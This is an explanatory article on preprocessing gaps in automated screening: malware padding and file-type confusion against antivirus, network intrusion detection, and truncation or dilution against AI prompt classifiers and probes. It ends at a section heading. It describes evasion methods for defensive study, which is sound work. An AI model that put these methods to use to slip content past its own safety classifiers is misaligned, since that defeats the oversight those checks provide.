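# Padding and preprocessing gaps in automated input screening, from antivirus to generative AI

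## What an input screen sees and what the protected system sees

An input screen is an automated check that labels an input harmful or harmless before another system acts on it. Spam filters, antivirus scanners and chatbot safety classifiers are all screens. The protected system is the one that uses the input after screening, such as an operating system, a document reader or a generative AI model. The screen and the protected system are separate programs, and they sometimes read the same input differently. Harmful material can then get past a screen that correctly labels everything it reads.

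When someone emails a PDF, the mail provider's scanner checks the file for malware before the message arrives. If the scanner finds nothing, the recipient's PDF reader opens the file on a different machine, with different code. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes how Gmail does the checking in stages. A fast scan looks for known patterns, a classifier identifies the file's type, and a scanner for that type examines the file more closely.

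Suppose someone pastes a long document into a chatbot and asks a question about it. A classifier checks the prompt, and if it finds nothing wrong, the language model answers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes screens of this kind, which check prompts sent to Google's Gemini models for requests for help with cyberattacks.

Money and time are the main reasons not to use a screen as capable as the protected system. Kramár and colleagues point out that checking every interaction with a comparable model could double the cost of the service. Nasr and colleagues write that the most advanced malware classifiers are likewise too slow and expensive to run on every file, at a scale of billions of emails a day. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early Anthropic system for screening prompts and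 replies added 23% to computing costs, which limited how practical it was to deploy. When Anthropic's researchers then built a stronger screen for the model Claude Opus 4, they started from Claude Haiku 3.5, a much smaller model, but the new screen still cost about 50% more to run than the old one.

Delay matters too, since the user is waiting. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) measured a small language model on a current NVIDIA chip. One short verdict took about 27 milliseconds, and four checks on a long answer took 107. Their startup is designing a chip meant to cut the verdict to under a millisecond, so they have an interest in making today's screening look slow. A faster chip would let a provider run bigger screens more often, but the screen and the protected system could still process an input differently.

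### Notation

Let x be the input as sent. The screen S and the protected system M both preprocess x. Preprocessing here means everything done to an input before a program judges or uses it, including cutting, resizing, resampling and transcribing. Let g be the screen's preprocessing and h the protected system's. The screen's verdict is then S(g(x)), and the protected system's behavior is M(h(x)).

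A preprocessing gap is a difference between what the screen receives, g(x), and what the protected system receives, h(x). Comparing the two directly can be awkward, because they may not even be in the same format (a scanner might work from a list of byte counts, a PDF reader from a page layout). There is a cleaner test. A gap exists when some pair of inputs, a and b, look the same after g but differ after h:

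g(a) = g(b), but h(a) ≠ h(b).

Suppose input a is harmless and input b is harmful. The screen receives the same thing in both cases, so it has to give both the same verdict, and it will either let b through or block a. More training won't help, because the difference between a and b was lost before the screen ran.

Conversely, a change to the input can alter g(x) but not h(x). Padding often does this. Padding is material that changes an input's length but not its effect on the protected system. If p is the padding, then M(h(x + p)) = M(h(x)), but the screen's verdict may change.

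### Three ways to miss harm

A screen may never read the harmful part of an input. Suppose a screen reads only the first 100 words of a document, but the language model it protects reads the whole thing. A harmful passage at word 120 would reach the model unscreened. Truncation, which means discarding everything beyond a fixed length, is common. For example, MalConv, a much-studied neural network for detecting malware, truncates program files.

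A screen may also read the whole input but interpret the harmful part differently from the system it protects. For example, a warehouse refuses deliveries in April, and an order arrives for 03/04. The software that checks orders uses the American date format, so it reads the date as March 4 and approves the order. The loading dock's software uses the British format and books the delivery for 3 April.

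Finally, the screen may read the harmful part correctly but still pass the input because of dilution, the weakening of a harmful signal as harmless material makes up more of the input. For example, a screen might give each sentence a harm score between 0 and 1 and flag a message when the average exceeds 0.5. If one sentence in a ten-sentence message scores 0.9 and the other nine score 0.1, the average is 0.18 and the message passes, although the screen would have flagged the harmful sentence by itself.

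Dilution can occur without a preprocessing gap. In the last example, g and h could be identical, and the fault would lie entirely in how S calculates its score. Matching g to h therefore doesn't prevent dilution, and correcting the calculation doesn't recover text that g discarded. Padding makes the diagnosis harder because the same added material can push a harmful passage past the cut-off in one screen and lower the average score in another.

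### Windows, scores and error rates

A screen can divide a long input into windows, fixed-length pieces that it scores one at a time, instead of truncating it. It then needs an aggregation rule to turn the scores into one verdict. Here are three common rules applied to two invented documents of ten windows each, all with a threshold of 0.5.

| Document | Mean | Maximum | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
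| Harmful: one window at 0.9, nine at 0.1 | 0.18, passes | 0.9, flagged | 1 vote of 10, passes |
| Harmless: one window at 0.6, nine at 0.1 | 0.15, passes | 0.6, flagged | 1 vote of 10, passes |

Using the highest window score catches a document with one harmful passage, but it also flags a harmless document with one odd passage. These false alarms become more likely as documents get longer. If each harmless window has a 1% chance of setting off the screen, and the windows are independent, the chance of a false alarm in a twenty-window document is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Windows from one document usually resemble each other, so the real figure would tend to be lower. Averaging the scores can miss a harmful passage because the harmless windows dilute its score, which is why Kramár and colleagues built screens around a maximum for long prompts.

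Two rates describe how well a screen works. Recall is the share of harmful inputs that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts are harmful. A screen with 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate flags 90 of the harmful prompts and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so more than half of its alarms are false. If only 10 of the 10,000 prompts were harmful, it would flag 9 of them and raise about 100 false alarms.

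Harmful inputs are rare in most traffic, so operators work to cut false alarms by fractions of a percent. Anthropic's early system refused 0.38% of production traffic, and the newer one that Cunningham and colleagues describe flagged 0.05%. Per million exchanges, that is 3,800 interruptions versus 500. A designer under this pressure will be reluctant to adopt any repair that raises false alarms, even one that closes a real gap.

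Both rates also depend on the test set. A screen tested only on short, tidy inputs can have a measured recall of 99% and still miss everything past its cut-off.

### The same problem on networks

Security researchers studied most of this in the late 1990s for a different kind of screen, the network intrusion detection system. This monitor reads copies of the traffic going to a network's computers and searches them for signs of attack. Data crosses a network in small packets, which can arrive late, twice or out of order. The destination computer reassembles them, and the monitor has to do the same separately. In the notation above, g is the monitor's reassembly and h is the destination's.

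*Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) showed that a network monitor and the destination it protects often read the same traffic differently, and named two ways this happens. In insertion, the monitor accepts a packet that the destination rejects. A monitor searching for the word ATTACK in a stream of one-letter packets might accept an extra X, read ATTXACK, and find no match. In evasion, the monitor rejects a packet that the destination accepts. If it rejects the first A, it reads TTACK while the destination receives ATTACK.

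A monitor that is too lax allows insertion and one that is too strict allows evasion, so a designer can't prevent both just by making the monitor stricter or laxer. In Ptacek and Newsham's tests of four commercial products, RealSecure and NFR accepted all three kinds of invalid packet that the test computer discarded. SessionWall-3 correctly ignored those packets, but it missed data that the test computer accepted in the opening packet of a connection. RealSecure and NFR caught that data.

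None of the four could find an attack in fragmented traffic, even when the fragments arrived in order. Fragmentation is the ordinary process by which networks split a large packet into smaller ones. NFR had working code for reassembling fragments, but its pattern search still failed on a data stream that arrived in fragments.

Bugs of that sort can be fixed. Ptacek and Newsham worried more that some packets have no single correct reading. When two fragments overlap and disagree, Windows NT kept the older data, while Linux took the newer data in some positions. A monitor can't determine what the destination will end up with unless it has information about the operating system running there. It may also need information about the packet's route, since some packets expire on the way, and about whether the destination has run out of memory and started dropping packets. So the monitor has to simulate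 every machine it watches, and it runs short of resources sooner than any of them. When it fails, traffic keeps flowing unchecked, which engineers call failing open. A system that fails closed blocks traffic instead.

The problem is now generally called "interpretation conflict", the title of *CWE-436* in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses. The entry lists firewalls, proxies and antivirus software as typical places to find it, and cites Ptacek and Newsham as its first example. The catalogue classes it as a fault between components that each behave correctly, which is a large part of why testing misses it. Ali and Smith's *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns* makes a similar argument about parsers, the code that turns raw input into structured data. Even when two parsers each look free of bugs, it is hard to prove that they agree on every input.

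### Making both sides read the same thing

Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, proposed an early remedy, a traffic normaliser that rewrites incoming traffic before either the monitor or the destination receives it. If two copies of the same stretch of data differ, for instance, the normaliser can overwrite the later copy with the earlier one. With this rewriting step written as n, the screen now computes S(g(n(x))) and the protected system computes M(h(n(x))). The designer chooses n so that g and h agree on anything n can produce, and so no longer has to know h in every detail.

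Handley and colleagues found more than 70 normalisations for the internet's basic protocols, and one ambiguity that normalising could not remove. Their program handled 100,000 packets a second in memory, which suggested that an ordinary PC of the time could keep up with a fast office link.

The normaliser also damaged some legitimate traffic. Handley and colleagues cite a packet's hop limit, the number of network links it may cross before expiring. Raising every limit guarantees that packets reach the destination but breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that depends on packets expiring. The normaliser must also hold data in memory while resolving conflicts, so an attacker can try to fill that memory. Unlike a passive monitor, it can fail closed, but then the attacker may be able to cut off innocent users. Handley and colleagues did not claim to have found the right balance, and they left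 that decision to each site.

An easier approach is to flag anything ambiguous as suspicious. This has limited value because, as Handley and colleagues note, real networks carry a fair amount of strange but harmless traffic. An alert that traffic is strange also doesn't identify the attack.

A December 2007 post to the IDS mailing list, a forum for intrusion detection specialists, compared normalising with three alternatives. The monitor can imitate each destination, setting g equal to h for each machine. It can follow several possible readings at once, though the post calls this fundamentally limited. Ten independent ambiguities with two readings each produce 1,024 versions to check. Or the destination can report what it received to the monitor.

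Imitation, in which the screen copies how the protected system reads its input, has the longest record, with mixed results. Two widely used network monitors, Snort and Suricata, let an administrator assign each computer the reassembly rules of its operating system. Those rules come from tests published in 2005 and 2007. *Overlapping data in network protocols* (Aubard, Mazel and colleagues, 2025) checked them against recent systems, using all nine ways in which two pieces of data can overlap and four families of operating system, or 36 comparisons for each protocol. For TCP, which carries most web traffic, Snort and Suricata each differed from the destination in one comparison. For IPv4, the older and simpler addressing layer underneath, Snort differed in 4 and Suricata in 8. Zeek, which has one fixed set of rules, differed in 11 for TCP and 9 for IPv4.

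Imitating the protected system works, but the imitation becomes outdated when that system changes. The operating systems had barely changed their handling of TCP since 2007, but Windows and Linux had both changed their handling of IPv4. As far as Aubard and colleagues could find, nobody had compared the monitors' rules with those of the operating systems since Ptacek and Newsham first raised the issue.

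In AI screening, an activation probe provides a close counterpart to help from the destination. The probe is a small classifier that reads the internal states of the model it guards. The model produces those states by processing h(x), so the probe works from what the model received rather than from a separate copy. It adds very little computation because the model has to compute the states anyway. A probe can still suffer from dilution. It also needs access to the model's internals and separate training for each model, as Manohararajah and Thangarasa note. A developer who rents a model through another company's interface therefore can't attach a probe and must work out h from the outside.

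## Size limits and partial scanning in antivirus

Antivirus scanners often skip very large files or read only part of them. Most have a maximum file size, and many also limit how many layers of an archive they open and how long they spend on one file. For at least a decade, attackers have padded malicious files until they are too big to scan.

In the notation above, g(x) is empty when the scanner skips a file. The scanner must therefore treat a virus and a harmless video the same way if both exceed the size limit, unless it uses details such as name and size.

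### Why scanners have limits

Scanning a big file takes time and memory. Krejsa writes in *GoFlateLoader*, a 2026 analysis for the security company Gen, that antivirus products limit deep scanning to avoid slowing down users' computers. Online analysis services also cap uploads to control bandwidth and storage costs.

A file-size limit can be too high for the hardware. NetApp's file servers send files to a separate machine for scanning. NetApp's *vscan timeouts occur when max-file-size is set too high* explains that with such a limit the scanner can't finish in the time allowed, and people may lose access to large files that a lower limit would have exempted from scanning.

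A scanner without limits is also easy to attack. A zip bomb is a small archive that expands to an enormous size, and in 2019 David Fifield published a new kind that reused overlapping pieces of data. Böck (2019), in *clamav*, reported that one grew from 42 kilobytes to 5 gigabytes and another from 10 megabytes to 281 terabytes. The files caused very high processor use in ClamAV, a free scanner that many mail servers run, and interrupting the scan didn't stop it. Anyone could have made such a server unusable by emailing it one of these files.

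ClamAV's developers first tried to recognise the overlapping pieces, but Fifield reviewed the fix and reported a way around it. A limit on the time spent on any scan works however the attacker builds the bomb, and the developers added one in a second release sixteen days after the first, according to the ClamAV (2019) release notes.

The manual page for ClamAV's configuration file, *clamd.conf*, now lists separate limits for the size of one file, the total data scanned, the depth of nested archives, the number of files in a container and the scanning time. A limit on file size alone wouldn't be enough, because an archive of many thousands of tiny files can tie up a scanner. The total data scanned includes both containers and their contents, so a 1 MB archive holding one 1 MB file counts as 2 MB. For several of these limits, the developers warn that too high a value could cause "severe damage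 to the system".

High size limits can also expose bugs. In 2025 ClamAV's developers fixed a flaw in its PDF parser that might have let an attacker run code on the scanning machine. The flaw affected only installations whose administrators had raised the size limits to about a gigabyte or more, according to ClamAV (2025).

### What happens to an oversized file

In March 2023 the criminals behind Emotet, a long-running malware operation that spreads by email, started sending padded Word documents. Cisco Talos' *Emotet switches to OneNote* describes ZIP archives as small as 646 KB that each contained a document of about 500 MB. Such an archive is well within a mail scanner's size limits, so the scanner would open it. The document inside is almost 800 times larger and would exceed many scanners' limits. How a scanner handles an oversized document depends on the product and its settings.

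Scanners often skip an oversized file and let it through, which is called failing open. ClamAV does this by default, without an alert. The maintainers of openSUSE Linux added a warning to their copy of the manual that ClamAV stops scanning at the limit and marks the file "OK" (Open Build Service, *clamav-document-maxsize.patch*). An administrator can't tell this result from that of a complete scan. NetApp's *Can the file support bypassing virus scan if the maximum file size* explains that NetApp's servers release oversized files unscanned even when scanning is set to mandatory.

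Some scanners read only part of a file. A user in *clamscan results*, an openSUSE forum thread, posted a ClamAV warning that an archive had expanded past the limit and that the program was scanning only a fixed number of bytes. Those bytes may include malware placed before the filler but miss malware placed after it. ClamAV also has lower limits for individual checks, such as searching a file for hidden programs, so a file can be small enough to scan but too large for some of the checks.

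An administrator can block oversized files instead. ClamAV has an optional alert for files that exceed its limits, and programs that use ClamAV may treat this alert like any other detection. GOV.UK, the British government's website, checks uploads with ClamAV before publishing them. Its developers' guide, *asset-manager*, shows that the software reports an over-limit upload as an infected file, and suggests raising the limits.

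Blocking files that exceed scan limits can stop a lot of ordinary mail. In October 2024, an administrator with about 60 users complained on a support forum for MDaemon, a mail server, that ClamAV's limits were sending 40 to 50 messages a day to quarantine, most of them under 1 MB. The log line in the thread, *Messages quarantined for ClamAV Heuristics.Limits.Exceeded.MaxFileSize and Heuristics.Limits.Exceeded.MaxRecursion*, shows that an attachment had exceeded the nesting limit, so a higher size limit wouldn't have helped.

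The last possibility is slower analysis, usually in a sandbox, an isolated computer that runs the file and records what it does. A sandbox is a sensible place for a suspicious large file, but most automated sandboxes silently skip files over their own size limits, according to *Vidar Stealer Unmasked*, a 2026 report by Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks.

A person can still examine the file. In *Size Matters for Many Security Controls*, Mertens describes a suspicious archive from October 2023 whose contents filled the analyst's disk. It held a 1 GB program that was mostly zeros. Mertens cut off most of the zeros and analysed the rest as usual. Only 3 of 54 scanners on VirusTotal, a service that runs many scanners on one file, had flagged the archive, though new malware can go undetected by most scanners for reasons other than size.

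### Changing a hash or exceeding a limit

Some attackers add just a few bytes of padding to change a file's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the whole file. Security products keep lists of the hashes of known malware, and one extra byte gives the file a new hash that isn't on the list. The scanner still reads the entire file, so its other checks still apply. Padding that pushes a file past a size limit can disable those checks as well.

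MITRE ATT&CK's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, uses "binary padding" for adding data either to change a file's hash or to make the file too large to scan. The Patchwork group added four random bytes to its files, apparently to change their hashes. The developers of the Comnie malware added 64 MB of garbage to deter scanners. APT29, a group that the US and British governments attribute to Russian intelligence, used large files to avoid products with fixed size limits.

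Adding a large amount of junk data to a malicious file can both change its hash and exclude it from some scans. Kaspersky's *Old Malware Tricks To Bypass Detection in the Age of Big Data* describes more than 20 copies of a malicious program that the company's researchers found in 2017, many of them over 100 MB. The installer had generated new junk each time it ran, so copies of the same program had different hashes. Once the researchers removed the junk, only six different files remained. They suspected that the attackers also wanted to hide from investigators who search hard drives with YARA, a pattern-matching tool, because YARA rules commonly exclude large files to make searches faster.

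MITRE lists 31 groups and malicious programs in its entry. It cites 2025 reports of random padding in ToneShell, a backdoor, and of a command that the North Korean group Kimsuky had padded with more than 100 spaces. The list is good evidence that many attackers pad their files, but weaker evidence that they do it because of size limits, since several entries concern junk code or a few added bytes, and some of the motives are analysts' guesses. MITRE also doesn't record how often padding succeeds.

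### Inflated malware since 2020

Padding can go in parts of a file other than the end. Grandoreiro, a program that steals banking details, was padded with huge images in its resources, the part of a Windows program that normally holds icons and pictures. In one example from ESET (2020), the resources took up 419 MB of a 425 MB file.

The 2023 Emotet campaign padded both its Word documents and the malware they downloaded. When a victim opened a document and enabled its macros (small embedded programs), it downloaded the main malware in another ZIP archive. Trend Micro's *Emotet returns, now adopts binary padding for evasion* reports that the attackers had padded this malware from 616 KB to 548.1 MB. Most of the filler was zeros, although some of the Word documents also contained passages from *Moby-Dick*.

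Emotet's operators switched from Word to OneNote files after nine days. Cisco Talos links the change to Microsoft's new restrictions on macros, so it doesn't show that scanners had learned to handle the padding. Other attackers kept using inflated files. *SuperSize Me*, from the security company Trellix, reports oversized Windows programs in every month of the company's 2023 records.

Attackers were still using the method in 2026. GoFlateLoader, a program that installs password-stealing malware, is typically 700 to 950 MB. Such programs nearly always try to detect a sandbox or resist debugging, but Krejsa found no such attempts in GoFlateLoader and concluded that any success at evasion came from its size. Gen had protected more than 33,000 users from it since April, which indicates how widely it spread, though the figure includes only attacks that Gen's own products caught.

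Unit 42 studied a separate campaign from April 2026 that distributed Vidar, another password stealer. The largest file was 491 MB, with 2.3 MB of real content. In November, Rogue Authority's *Five layers deep* (2026) described a fake advertising contract that came with 101 MB of random bytes inside a digitally signed program file. The AI model Claude did that analysis and wrote it up for a small security blog, so it is a weaker source than the vendors' reports.

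| Malware | Before padding | After padding | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| XXMM loader, 2017 (Kaspersky) | 1.1 MB | 106 MB | Generated junk at the end |
| Grandoreiro, 2020 (ESET) | About 6 MB | 425 MB | Images inside the program |
| Emotet, 2023 (Trend Micro) | 616 KB | 548 MB | Zeros at the end |
| Vidar loader, 2026 (Unit 42) | 2.3 MB | 491 MB | Zeros at the end |
| Fake contract, 2026 (Rogue Authority) | About 5 MB | 106 MB | Random bytes in the signed part |

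### Removing the filler

Defenders can respond by raising the limit. Intezer's *How Hackers Use Binary Padding to Outsmart Sandboxes and Infiltrate Your Systems* calls this an arms race that burdens both sides, since attackers have to send bigger files. Repetitive filler, however, adds very little to what attackers send, because a compressed archive stores a long run of zeros as little more than an instruction to repeat them. The 491 MB Vidar file compresses to about 2.4 MB, but the defender has to handle the full size.

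Unit 42 recommends removing runs of zeros before applying the size limit, which would make the Emotet and Vidar files small enough for a normal scan. This takes some computing because the scanner has to expand the archive and read through the filler, so it still needs an overall limit to stop zip bombs. Trimming can also remove too much. Mertens advises leaving some of the zeros in place, and legitimate programs sometimes have certificates or compressed data after their main content.

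Stripping zeros does not work against random filler, which has no long runs to remove. But random filler compresses poorly, which makes the malware harder to deliver. Trellix built two test programs with about 10 MB of filler each, one random and one a single repeated byte, and only the repetitive one compressed to a small fraction of its size. The fake advertising contract travelled in a 126 MB archive, which is impractical to email. Stripping zeros is therefore worthwhile even though attackers can switch to random filler.

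A scanner can instead work out where the real content ends. A Windows program begins with a table giving the position and size of each section, and Windows ignores anything after the last section. A diary from the SANS Internet Storm Center explains that adding the last section's size to its starting position gives the end of the program. The scanner can then ignore the rest, whether or not it is random.

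The same approach works on older Word files, which consist of 512-byte sectors and an index of them. Trellix examined a padded document whose index had room for 512 sectors. Including one more sector for the header, the document could use at most 513 × 512 = 262,656 bytes. The file was 538,142,720 bytes, so more than 99.9% of it was filler.

Grandoreiro's images are harder to remove because they sit inside a section that Windows recognises. Trellix deleted similar images from another malicious program and found that it still ran, but a scanner can't repeat that experiment on every file. Some attackers combine methods. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Definition of 'overkill'* describes a program padded from about 260 KB to 130 MB, with 54 copies of one picture among its resources and more than 75 MB of zeros at the end.

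Digital signatures also complicate the removal of filler. In the fake contract case, the signature covered the filler, so removing the filler would invalidate the signature. A scanner would have to check the signature on the original file and then analyse a trimmed copy.

Parsing also takes more engineering than stripping zeros. Each format needs its own parser, and each parser can contain bugs like the one in ClamAV's PDF code. If a parser and Windows determine the end of a program differently, the scanner may discard the malware along with the filler.

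### Reading more, or watching what the file does

A streaming scanner checks each piece of a file as it arrives and then discards it, so it doesn't have to hold the whole file in memory. At one gigabyte per second, it could read a 500 MB document in half a second. The 281-terabyte zip bomb would still take more than three days, so the scanner needs a time limit too. Streaming also suits simple pattern searches better than analysis that has to read the file out of order, as with ZIP archives, which keep their main index at the end.

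Behavioural analysis depends much less on file size because the security software monitors what a program does once it runs. Zeros at the end of the file don't change the program's behaviour, and Windows doesn't load them into memory with the program. Trend Micro recommends behavioural monitoring against Emotet. MITRE considers padding hard to prevent and suggests looking for unusually large files that contain little legitimate content and then start running.

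Behavioral monitoring can detect malware only once it runs. Running it in a sandbox takes time and computing power, and on a user's machine it may do damage before the security software stops it. Malware can also interfere with the monitoring. For example, the Vidar program that Unit 42 studied tries to disable a Windows interface that security software uses to inspect scripts.

Some files will exceed a scanner's limits whatever method it uses. The scanner should report them as "not fully scanned" rather than harmless or infected. A mail server could then hold an oversized Word document from a stranger and deliver a large video from a colleague. ClamAV's optional alert comes close to this, but it uses the same word, "FOUND", as a virus alert. openSUSE's *clamav-document-maxsize.patch* cautions that the alert doesn't imply infection and that software using ClamAV should be able to handle it,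 but GOV.UK's software classified such files as infected.

A third verdict means more work for administrators, who need a rule for these files and someone to review the ones the rule doesn't settle. They also need to know which limit a file exceeded. ClamAV developer Snyder explained in *A MAJOR problem with "remote" scanning using ClamAV* (December 2025) that when a file exceeds several limits, ClamAV normally reports only one. An administrator could raise the size limit and then find that scanning the same file exceeds the time limit.

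## When the scanner misreads the file type

A scanner that gets a file's type wrong can read every byte and still miss the malware. The type determines which parser extracts the contents, and often which specialist detector or part of the virus database the scanner uses. A scanner that mistakes a Word document for a picture won't look for macros. If the recipient's computer then opens the file in Word, the macros may run.

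In the notation above, the screen's preprocessing g begins with a guess at the type, and a wrong guess affects everything after it.

Scanners identify a file's type from its contents rather than its name, because people can rename a file or open it with any program. They often look for characteristic bytes near the start. ClamAV, for example, compared the beginning of a file with an ordered list of patterns and stopped at the first match. This works on ordinary files, but some formats allow unrelated data at the start, so one file can match two patterns. Some files are valid in two formats at once. *On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (2024) explains that a scanner that detects only one of the formats may extract the wrong features or check the wrong virus signatures.

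### An early test of 36 scanners

In *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit*, Jana and Shmatikov (2012) made the first systematic study of the problem. They took five simple viruses and changed only the descriptive fields of the files that carried them. A change succeeded if a scanner caught the original file but missed the altered one, which an ordinary application or operating system could still process. They found 45 successful changes, and all 36 scanners they tested were vulnerable.

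Some of the changes made the scanner misidentify the file's type. Jana and Shmatikov called these chameleon attacks. In werewolf attacks, the scanner and the application interpreted the file's structure differently. Every scanner failed against both kinds of attack.

One common failure came from ignoring the checksums in an archive. This let scanners accept damaged archives, which can still contain a virus. But the program that unpacked the archive treated a bad checksum as a sign that it had lost its place, and searched ahead for the next file. Scanners that skipped the check did not search ahead, and 35 of the 36 missed the virus. A scanner that accepts more files than the application does can therefore still miss something the application finds.

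Jana and Shmatikov mostly tested command-line scanners, which don't monitor running programs, so the results apply best to mail servers and network gateways. A scanner on the user's own computer can have an advantage because it can check files after the user unpacks them. ClamAV caught a virus this way after the user unpacked a malformed archive to the disk. It still missed an infected Word document that the user opened directly, because it had no access to the office program's parsed version of the document.

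### Why a better parser isn't enough

A scanner could avoid misreading files by imitating the recipient's application, as network monitors imitate operating systems. Jana and Shmatikov thought this close to hopeless for a scanner that protects many computers. It would have to reproduce every application's parser, including the bugs, and there are far more applications than operating systems.

File formats also leave a lot undefined, and applications differ in how they accept broken files. Jana and Shmatikov cite a finding that up to 68% of Windows programs in circulation departed from the official format, so a scanner that blocked every malformed file would be unusable. They also cite a list of 743 compatibility bugs between OpenOffice and Microsoft Office, 238 of them involving file processing, even though OpenOffice's developers had spent years trying to read Microsoft's files correctly.

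*My ZIP isn't your ZIP* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 ZIP parsers written in 19 programming languages and found that almost every pair disagreed about some files. It sorted the disagreements into 14 types, 10 of them new, and showed that attackers could use some of them to get past secure email gateways. Office documents and Android apps also use the ZIP format, so the disagreements affect more than archives.

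Email programs can differ in how they read the message as well as the attachment. *Inbox Invasion* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied MIME, the format that packs attachments into a message. It tested 16 attachment detectors, including those of Gmail and iCloud, and 7 email programs such as Outlook, and found 19 new evasion methods. Together, these methods affected every detector and program tested.

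Developers can look for these disagreements with differential testing, which gives the same input to several programs and compares the results, without needing their source code. Jana and Shmatikov's tool changed only one field at a time, but it found dozens of parsing errors in 21 scanners. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) extends the method to pickle, a format for saving Python objects.

When a scanner misreads a file, the mistake is only dangerous if the recipient's software can use the file. In March 2026 CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, warned that antivirus scanners could fail to unpack ZIP files with malformed headers. It withdrew the warning 15 days later. CERT/CC's *Retraction of "Antivirus and Endpoint Detection and Response Archive Scanning Engines"* (2026) explains that standard unpacking tools couldn't open the files either, so an attacker would need a special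 program on the victim's computer to extract the contents.

### Scanning every plausible reading

A scanner that can't tell which file type is correct can treat the file as every type it matches, as Jana and Shmatikov suggested. An attacker could then slow the scanner down with files that match a great many types, so the scanner would have to reject files with an abnormally high number of matches.

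Chen, who worked on both the ZIP and MIME studies, proposes in *Defensive Handling of MIME Parsing Ambiguities in Email Delivery* (2026) that a mail server parse each message twice, once strictly by the standards and once as tolerantly as common email programs do. The server then scans every attachment that either reading produces. If the tolerant reading turns up something the strict one didn't, the server quarantines the message by default, even if the scan finds no malware. It also blocks or quarantines messages that exceed its resource limits.

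The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document and not an agreed standard. It gives no figure for how much legitimate mail the rules would hold up. Chen recommends that operators log ambiguous messages before they block any, which would give them that figure for their own traffic.

Another approach is for the scanner to use the application's own interpretation of the file, which leaves only one to check. Jana and Shmatikov proposed splitting an application so that its parser sends its results to a scanner before the rest of the program receives them. The parser runs with few privileges, so malware that takes it over gains little. The drawback is that every application's developer has to cooperate.

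Sharing code is a more modest step. ClamAV used a decompression library with the same origins as gzip, and two of the attacks that worked on other scanners failed against ClamAV. A scanner could also open each file in a virtual copy of the recipient's computer, but the copy would need the same software and would have to imitate the user's response to questions such as whether to repair a damaged file.

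### A learned file identifier in Gmail

Gmail relies partly on Magika, a small neural network that identifies file types, to choose specialist scanners. Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues trained it on 24 million files to recognise 113 types (*Magika*, 2024).

Older tools use handwritten rules and can be brittle. One labelled a snippet of JavaScript as plain text until someone removed the spaces around an equals sign. Magika had an average F1 score of 99%, where F1 combines the share of files of a type that a tool finds with how often it is right. The best older tool scored 88% on the types it supported. Fratantonio and colleagues estimated that Magika sent several million more files a day to Gmail's Office document scanners.

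Magika is fast partly because it reads only 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file. That total of 1,536 bytes is about 0.15% of a one-megabyte file. Magika's developers considered reading more, but that would have slowed it down, and these three pieces were enough to identify most ordinary files. An attacker trying to make Magika misidentify a file therefore had to consider only those 1,536 bytes.

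Nasr and colleagues tested how easily an attacker could make Magika misidentify a file. Gmail was then using the same model that Google had released to the public, so they could study the production model directly. Their test set had 1,130 files, ten of each type. Changing five bytes was enough to fool Magika on 90% of the files when they ignored whether the changed files still worked.

The researchers then required each file to keep working, and tested seven common formats, including PDF, Word and ZIP. By changing 13 bytes, less than 1% of what Magika reads, they could misroute 90% of the files. This result is more realistic, but it covers fewer formats and files. If the files all came from the main test set, with ten of each type, there were only about 70.

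The wrong specialist may still recognise the malware in a misrouted file, or another part of Gmail may block it. Nasr and colleagues therefore tested the whole system, with the Gmail team's permission, by emailing a malicious PDF between two accounts they controlled. Gmail delivered it. They had picked a PDF that popular antivirus scanners didn't detect, so the experiment didn't test Gmail's first, signature-based scan. Gmail also has routing rules separate from Magika, and the researchers had to present the file in a way that avoided them, which made the recipient's computer less likely to open it normally. The delivery proved that the weakness was real, but one file isn't enough to estimate how often the attack would succeed against the full system.

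### Keeping the production model secret

Google could make the attack harder by running a private model in Gmail that differed from the public one. An attacker would then have to train substitute models and hope that changes that fooled them would also fool Gmail. Nasr and colleagues call this a transfer attack and tested several ways to stop it.

The simplest defense was to retrain the model from a different random starting point. This cut the attacker's success rate from 90% to 35% when the attacker used one substitute model and changed ten bytes. But an attacker who trained more substitutes, and made changes that fooled all of them, could get close to the original rate. Changing the network's architecture also helped against a single substitute, but less against a varied set.

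Secret byte offsets worked better against an attack based on one substitute model, greatly reducing its success. The private model still read 1,536 bytes, but from positions shifted by up to a few hundred bytes, so the attacker no longer knew exactly which bytes it read. With as many as 4,096 substitutes, each using different offsets, the attack's success rate rose above 90%.

The offsets failed because too few of the choices differed enough to matter. Two models whose positions differ by a few bytes read mostly the same material, so a change that fools one has a good chance of fooling the other. An attacker can therefore cover the plausible range with substitute models, without learning the exact positions. Gmail's responses to test files can also reveal roughly where the private model is reading, so the attacker needs fewer substitutes. Jana and Shmatikov had already called secrecy a weak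 defence for file processing, after finding dozens of flaws in commercial scanners whose code they had never seen.

Training thousands of substitutes would still take a lot of computing time. The original Magika took almost seven days to train on one graphics card. At that rate, 4,096 models would take about 77 years on one card, or four weeks on a thousand. Substitutes may be quicker to train, but secret offsets would probably still deter many attackers.

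Adversarial training had a more obvious drawback. The developer adds deliberately altered files, correctly labeled, to the training data so that the model learns to resist the changes. Training against changes of up to 10 bytes reduced accuracy on unaltered files from 99% to 97%, and training against changes of up to 15 bytes reduced it to below 90%. Attacks that changed more bytes than the model was trained against still succeeded almost every time. Gmail's scanner handles hundreds of billions of files a week. If the two-point loss carried over to that traffic, Magika would misidentify two billion more files in every hundred billion, and some of those would not reach the right scanner, even without an attack.

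Nasr and colleagues also changed the public model so that it responded to small edits differently from the private one. This had little effect on accuracy and helped against attackers who used a single substitute model, but attackers could recover much of their success by training more substitutes in the same way.

### Scrambling the input with a secret key

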